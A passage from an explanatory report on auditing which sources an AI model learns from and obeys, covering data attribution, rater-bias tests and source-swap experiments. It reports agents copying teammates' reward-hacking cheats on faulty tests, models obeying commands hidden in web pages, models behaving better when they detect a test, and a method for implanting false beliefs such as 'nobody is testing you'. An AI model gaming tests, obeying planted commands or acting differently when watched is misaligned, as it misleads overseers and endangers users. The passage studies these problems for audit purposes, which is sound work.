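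In some versions, the researchers added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the marker. This raised the belief rate further but made it less informative, because a model can learn to hide its source without believing the claim any more firmly. So the researchers looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's internal activity. These words appeared often when the original model read a false fact, but rarely when the trained model read one inside the marker. When a user objected twice, however, the trained model abandoned the fact more often than models fine-tuned on that fact alone did.

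The method is meant for research, for example to make a model believe during a safety test that nobody is testing it. In a deployed assistant, such a marker would need the same protection as a system message, because anyone who could write inside it could change what the model accepts as true.

### Examples as teachers

A source can also teach by example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents copy cheating from their teammates. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass a particular test and required them to report any task they couldn't complete properly.

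When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, which a program labelled as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Nobody with authority had lifted the rule against cheating, but 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The example doesn't explain all of the rise from 7% to 94%, because the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat when working alone. Another experiment changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

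Agents might copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because it shows them how to pass the test. The results support both explanations. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so the approval mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Deleting a rejected cheat from the record might work better than labelling it, though Vaid didn't test this.

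Seeing an accepted cheat affected later behavior mainly within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, agents cheated 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, and 32% of the time if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also placed one permanent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, without any acceptance labels. When the honest agents stayed silent, 30% of agents were cheating by the last round of the first problem, but on the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents counted did.

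Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent posted a message about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. Claude Opus 5.5 needed no warning and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Claude model or task. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

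## Auditing which sources a system learns from and obeys

An audit of a system's teachers compares the weight its developers intended each source to have with the weight the model learned to give it. The table lists the audit's five steps and the access each one requires.

| Step | Access needed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Records | Internal documents and samples of the data | Which weights the developers set |
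| 2. Training text | The training data, the training code and computing power | Whether a source changes what a model learns |
| 3. Preference data | Single judgements, with rater IDs, times and answer order | Whether judgements depend on anything besides the answers |
| 4. Finished model | Permission to send prompts; internal activity for probes | Whose claims and instructions the model follows in the situations tested |
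| 5. Comparison | The other results, and saved versions of the model from each training stage | Where learned weights depart from intended ones, and at which stage |

Someone outside the company can usually do only step four, and only by sending prompts.

### Step one: collect the records

For pretraining text, the auditor needs the quality classifier's reference set or rating instructions, the filter rules and cut-offs, the mixture weights, and the number of tokens each source supplied after filtering. The auditor also needs a sample of rejected pages, because the surviving data can't show what is missing. A purely random sample may miss small sources. If a filter rejected 10 million pages and 2,000 of them came from hospitals, a random sample of 500 would contain 0.1 hospital pages on average. Sampling each important source separately is better.

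For judgements, the auditor needs rater IDs, screening tests, discarded judgements, and every dated version of the guidelines. If a model did the rating, its version and instructions replace the rater ID. For the prompt, the auditor needs the ranking of roles and a list of who can write into each one. Records can be wrong or out of date, so it is worth rerunning the filter on a few thousand raw pages to see whether it makes the same decisions.

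The public sees much less. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. For text, the developer ticks one of three size ranges, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The developer names any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of the same type that it used. If it crawled the web itself, it lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content, while small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. It also says whether it used licensed data, users' data or model-written data, and names any models on the market that wrote the model-written data.

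The template doesn't require the exact mix of sources, so nobody can work out source weights from it. A hospital with a small website would probably not appear in the list of domains, even if the developers had given its pages a very large weight. The template also leaves out data selection meant to make a model more capable, which includes most quality filtering. For human-labelled data and human feedback, developers only have to give a narrative description, without the number of raters or their guidelines. The mandatory sections don't cover text that reaches the model only through a prompt, and no part of the template covers role rules. The European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline", and developers may publish more.

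California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires a similar public summary, including whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the datasets. It doesn't require source weights either.

The EU duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. In January 2026 compliance was still poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 checks for judging the summaries, but a thorough search found only five summaries, none of them from a major developer. Anthropic has since published one for Claude Opus 5. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover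 or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

### Step two: remove a source and retrain

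Even complete records show only how much weight the designers intended each source to have. To measure a source's actual influence, an auditor can train two small models, one with the source and one without it, because retraining at full size would cost far too much.

Removing a source also leaves the model with less text, which can change its answers whatever the source contained. The auditor should therefore train a further model that loses the same amount of similar text chosen at random. Then

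effect of the source = error rate without the random text − error rate without the source

Suppose a small model gives the forum's wrong dose in 40% of its answers. The rate falls to 15% without the forum, and to 37% without an equal amount of other health text. The forum's effect is 37 − 15 = 22 points, less than the 25 points from a simple before-and-after comparison.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran a careful version of this test to find out which sentences teach a model grammar. They trained models with about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia text and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they removed 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the text, that ranked highly on an influence estimate but did not contain the pattern. For the control models, they removed the same number of random sentences, matched for length and word frequency.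 Each retrained model started from the same random parameters as its original and was trained on the remaining text in the same order.

Removing the selected sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 patterns and all five sets of starting parameters. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Five sets are about the minimum for such a test, because if the choice of sentences made no difference, all five comparisons would still come out in the predicted direction one time in 32, or about 3% of the time. With four sets, this would happen about 6% of the time.

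Where the researchers could compare the two, removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern generally did less harm than removing the indirect ones. A model can evidently learn a pattern from text that never shows it. In the medical case, an auditor who removed only the forum posts that state a dose might miss posts about how many tablets people take or how long a packet lasts.

Removing text can also change answers on other subjects. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) removed sentences that linked pairs such as Warsaw and Poland from a model's training text. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the pair if that one was fairly rare. On 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, and some answers improved. For example, removing Warsaw left one fewer city competing with Prague as the answer for the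 capital of the Czech Republic. An auditor should therefore also test some unrelated questions.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining once for every source soon becomes too expensive. The experiments by Dai and colleagues took about 5,700 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPU-hours), although the models were tiny. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document from a single trained model:

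change in loss on an answer ≈ (1/N) g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

N is the number of training documents, g_z is the gradient of the loss on the document, and g_q is the gradient of the loss on the answer. If the result is positive, the answer would become less probable without the document. H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the average training loss curves in each direction. Removing one document moves the parameters less in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving them would quickly raise the loss on the other documents.

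With a single parameter, the formula is ordinary division. If g_q = 0.5, g_z = 0.8, H = 2 and N = 1,000, the loss would rise by 0.5 × 0.8 / (2 × 1,000) = 0.0002. If H were 0.2, it would rise by 0.002. For a model with 67 million parameters, H has about 4.5 quadrillion entries, far too many to compute. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways around this. GradSim leaves H out, TrackStar approximates it from the gradients, and K-FAC builds it layer by layer from much smaller tables. Their project used 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs, even though they scored only a sample of about 5 million sentences and their largest model was the size of GPT-2 medium, which dates from 2019.

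The formula assumes that training has reached a point where the loss function curves upward in every direction. Developers rarely train language models that far, and the usual corrections change what the formula estimates. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret their scores as measuring how strongly the model would respond if a sentence were given more weight, not as forecasting what retraining would do. The formula also scores each document separately, so it can give low scores to both copies of a guideline that the model needs.

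Sindlinger and colleagues tested the scores on things that a model had learned only when certain sentences were in its training data, and measured what share of the ten top-ranked sentences were of that kind. The share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. A simple keyword search found the reflexives every time. When K-FAC ranked sentences for facts from Wikipedia, 19% of the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66% mentioned only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", probably because the way the researchers scaled the scores favoured very short texts.

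A low figure doesn't necessarily mean the method failed. "The boy hurt his knee" may really help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", and retraining experiments by Dai and colleagues show that indirect evidence can matter a lot. But an auditor can't tell from the score alone whether a source taught the model indirectly or the method picked it by mistake. The estimates can also be unstable. In one small comparison on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports poor results from two influence methods, one of which sometimes gave different results when rerun with the same settings. An auditor can reasonably use influence scores to choose which sources to remove, but should retrain the model without those sources before blaming any of them.

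### Tracing an answer to matching text

Another method, which takes much less compute, is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open OLMo models. For the largest of them, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training text in about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

The tool is fast because its index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow, so it can look up a phrase roughly as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. From each point in the answer, it finds the longest run of words that also appears in the training data. It then multiplies the relative frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 runs. It retrieves up to ten documents for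 each run and lists the documents most relevant to the whole conversation first.

A match shows that the words were in the data but doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The tool's developers warn against reading it as proof or treating the document as a citation. If the medical assistant writes "no more than 4 grams in 24 hours", the trace may lead to a hospital page, but so many other pages give the same limit that the assistant would probably write this sentence without that page.

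OLMoTrace's highlighting can mislead because it merges overlapping matches. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that a highlighted passage may not occur as a whole anywhere in the training data. If one page contained "no more than 4 grams" and another "4 grams in 24 hours", the user would see a single highlight.

The tool also misses sources whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. In longer passages, the new names broke the code into short, common fragments, and the tool no longer ranked the true source first. Matches may also lie in the parts of an answer that matter least. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's moral judgements and found 86% of the matching text in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision.

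If the assistant recommends 6 grams and the trace finds no matching sentence, the assistant may still have learned the dose from forum posts that worded it differently. Tracing is most useful for checking whether a particular text got past the filters and for finding texts to test in a removal experiment.

### Step three: test the preference data

Raters leave no text in the model's answers to trace, so the auditor has to start from their judgements. The ideal dataset has one row for each judgement, with a rater ID, the time, the topic, the order of the two answers and the version of the guidelines. A code is enough for the ID. The auditor can then fit a model such as

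log-odds of choosing A = g + a·o + b·h·f

Here g covers everything fixed about the pair, including which answer is better. The order o is 1 if A came first and −1 if B did, h is the hours since the rater's session began, and f is 1 if A is the more comforting answer and −1 if B is. If a is 0.2, raters choose the first of two equally good answers 55% of the time. If b is 0.05, then after six hours they choose the more comforting of two equally good answers 57% of the time, ignoring order. The developers can estimate a and b only if they have shown some pairs in both orders and at different times.

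The hours are a proxy for the rater's state of mind, which nobody records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose other proxies, such as the share of distressing prompts in a rater's recent work. They distinguish two sources of strain that could affect judgements. Strain from the prompts that raters are comparing should make their preferences drift within a session. If the strain comes from earlier shifts spent reviewing abusive posts, the effect should be delayed, and the auditor would need each rater's past assignments to find it. Their hypothesis would gain support if the drift followed exposure and remained after the auditor controlled for topic, model version and changes to the guidelines, and would lose support if those factors explained the drift.

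Without rater IDs, an auditor can see that average preferences moved, but can't tell whether the raters changed their preferences or different people were at work. Suppose one group chooses the comforting answer 46% of the time and another chooses it 66% of the time, and these rates stay the same all day. In the morning, the first group supplies 80% of the judgements, so the average is 50%. In the evening, it supplies 30%, so the average rises to 60%, although no rater's preferences have changed. Without IDs, the auditor also can't count how many judgements each person supplied, check whether people agree with their own earlier choices, or remove one person's judgements and retrain.

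Shared working conditions make small shifts hard to detect even with IDs. If raters work in groups of n, and judgements within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number of judgements is in effect divided by

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

With 1,000 independent judgements, an even split has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the 1,000 raters fall into groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the variance is larger by a factor (D) of 20.9. The margin grows by the square root of D, to about 14 points, so a shift of 3 points would be too small to detect.

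If the records show that raters judge differently late in the day, tiredness may not be the cause. Supervisors may hold back the hardest prompts until then. Assigning prompts to times at random would rule this out. To find out whether the change affected the reward model, the developers could retrain it without the late judgements and compare it with a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen judgements. The usual check is whether a reward model predicts judgements it hasn't seen, but this can't reveal the problem if those judgements come from the same tired raters.

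Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also describe an audit for people who can't see any preference data. The auditor collects at least five answers to each of 200 prompts and tests whether a model is unusually validating when people are in distress. The audit could find such a pattern but couldn't trace it to the raters.

### Step four: swap the source

Anyone who can send prompts can test whose claims a finished model follows. The auditor repeats a claim, changing only who makes it. For the medical assistant, the claim could be a wrong dose for a drug whose dose the assistant normally gets right.

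| Prompt | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | – | The starting point |
| Irrelevant sentence added | Question alone | How often answers change for no good reason |
| Wrong dose, no source | Question alone | The effect of the claim itself |
| Wrong dose, from the hospital | Wrong dose, no source | The effect of naming the hospital |
| Wrong dose, from a forum user | Wrong dose, from the hospital | The effect of swapping the source |
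| The forum user's claim, pasted twice | The claim, pasted once | The effect of repetition |
| Right dose, from each source | Wrong dose, same source | Whether the assistant can tell good claims from bad |

If a prompt contains two conflicting claims, the auditor should run it in both orders or choose the order at random, because some models favour whichever comes first. Schuster and colleagues used both orders. They also put the two claims in identically formatted tables so that writing style couldn't affect the result.

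Small differences in wording can spoil a comparison between sources. Ravikiran and Vohra kept the same wrong option across all their misleading hints, but in English their expert "chose" it while their student "guessed" it, so a difference between the two could come from the verb. Their results also show why an audit needs a baseline without hints. GPT-5.4 gave the suggested wrong answer 21.4% of the time, but it also got many of those questions wrong without a hint. Among the questions it had answered correctly without a hint, it switched to the suggested option 10.1% of the time. An auditor should also report unusable answers, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no valid answer in 11% of the trials with misleading sources.

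Asking a model which source it trusts is a poor substitute for testing which one it follows when sources disagree. Schuster and colleagues did both, and in 38 of 195 comparisons, models significantly preferred one source when asked and the other in practice.

The number of questions limits what the test can detect. Suppose the assistant adopts the forum's wrong dose on 40 of 400 questions, a rate of 10%. The margin of error is

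1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) ≈ 0.029

or about 3 points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. A difference between two rates is less certain than either rate. If the auditor used 400 different questions for the hospital and the assistant adopted the dose on 56 of them, or 14%, the difference of 4 points would have a margin of about 4.5. It could easily be chance. With 400 questions for each source, the true rates would have to be about 10% and 17% for the test to have an 80% chance of finding a difference. Detecting 10% against 13% would take about 1,800 questions for each.

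Using the same questions for both sources makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the assistant adopts the dose from both sources on 32 questions, only from the hospital on 24 and only from the forum on 8. The rates are still 14% and 10%, but the margin is now

1.96 × √(24 + 8 − (24 − 8)² / 400) / 400 ≈ 0.027

The difference is 4 points with a margin of error of 2.7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. An auditor who compares many pairs of sources needs a stricter threshold. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level is 64%.

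The same design works for instructions. The auditor places one harmless command, such as ending the answer with a particular word, in the system, developer, user and tool messages in turn. Wording the command once like a user's request and once like part of a web page shows whether the assistant relies on the role marker or on style. If the auditor can read the model's internal activity, role probes can also show whether the model represents the command as coming from the user. Even if the assistant ignores the command on all 400 test pages, the true failure rate could be as high as 3/400, or about 0.75%.

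### Testing how deeply a model believes a claim

Source swaps show how a model treats a claim in its prompt. To check a claim the model may have learned in training, the auditor can use the tests that Slocum and colleagues developed with 24 false facts, including the one about baking cakes at 450°F.

The first group of tests measures generality, or whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. The researchers asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a bakery kitchen and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response fitted the true temperature or the false one. The medical auditor could ask the assistant to program a pill reminder or estimate how many packets a ward needs each week.

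The second group of tests measures robustness. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had read the claim only in a system prompt used it in practical tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Most models fine-tuned on documents kept it, unless it was absurd. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text. A single question can therefore give the wrong idea of what a model believes.

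For the third group, the auditor needs access to the model's internal activity. The researchers trained a probe on 200 ordinary questions to separate true statements from false ones, then used it to classify the implanted claims. After the model was fine-tuned on documents, the probe classified most of these claims as true. A stricter probe, also trained on examples of implanted facts, could still identify most of the false ones, though not the most plausible. That doesn't prove that the model disbelieved those it identified, because the documents written for the false facts used more words of surprise than normal web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

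These tests measure how firmly the model holds a claim, regardless of where it learned the claim. If the assistant believes the forum's dose, only a removal experiment can show that it learned the dose from the forum.

### Step five: compare the weights and choose repairs

The comparison is simple for instructions, because a command on a web page should have no effect and any rate clearly above zero is a fault. It is harder for training text, because the two weights are in different units. The forum's share of the data might be 5% and its effect on wrong doses 22 points, but neither number determines what the other should be. Before testing, the auditor should therefore write down what the design implies, for example that guidelines should affect dose answers more than the forum does. The results for the medical assistant might look like this.

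| Source | Intended influence | Measured influence | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Large, on doses | Removing them changes 4% of dose answers | Add more varied documents that agree with them |
| Forum | Small, on doses | Removing it cuts wrong doses by 22 points | Filter its dosing posts or lower its weight |
| Late-session judgements | Same as the others | They favour comforting answers by 7 points | Shuffle the prompts and collect new judgements |
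| Commands on web pages | None | The assistant obeys 3% | Train on role conflicts; require approval before it sends records |

The developers can find the stage that needs repair by running the same questions on versions of the model saved after pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the model already gives the wrong dose after pretraining, new raters won't remove the cause. If the assistant starts giving in to patients only after reinforcement learning, the reward model is a better place to look. A base model may not understand a chat format, so its questions should be written as passages for it to continue.

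When there are several faults, a rough priority is

expected harm = how often the situation arises × failure rate × severity

Suppose one conversation in 100 involves a dose that the forum gets wrong, the assistant repeats the error 5% of the time, and the severity is 10. The expected harm per conversation is 0.005. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a hidden command, the assistant obeys 3% of the time, and the severity is 100, the expected harm is 0.0003, so the dose errors are the higher priority. But attackers will plant more commands once they learn that the assistant obeys them, so the low frequency may not last.

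After a repair, the auditor should repeat the tests with new questions and check that the repair hasn't caused new faults, such as the system ignoring pharmacists' corrections.

### When the audit itself misleads

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with real users. Suppose an assistant obeys 10% of hidden commands when it doesn't suspect a test, and none when it does. If it recognises 80% of the auditor's pages as tests, the measured rate will be 2%. An auditor can check for this by placing the same command in obviously artificial pages and in copies of real conversations. If the rates differ, the rate from the copies is the better estimate of behaviour with real users, although the assistant may have recognised some of those as tests too.

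Artificial sources keep real reputations from affecting the result, but the auditor should also include the actual hospitals and forums that the medical assistant will use. Making some of the test claims true also helps, because an assistant that ignores every source would get a perfect score if all the claims were false.

The small models in step two may learn from different text than the full-sized model does. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* cites earlier work in which the documents that scored as most influential for small models mostly shared words with the answer, while those for larger models resembled it more abstractly. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the results for reflexives changed with scale even within the narrow range they tested, and that fewer of the top-ranked sentences contained a reflexive when the model had more training. An auditor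 can train proxies of three or four sizes and check whether the forum's effect keeps the same direction and roughly the same size. If the effect shrinks steadily or changes sign, the auditor can't base a claim about the large model on the small ones.
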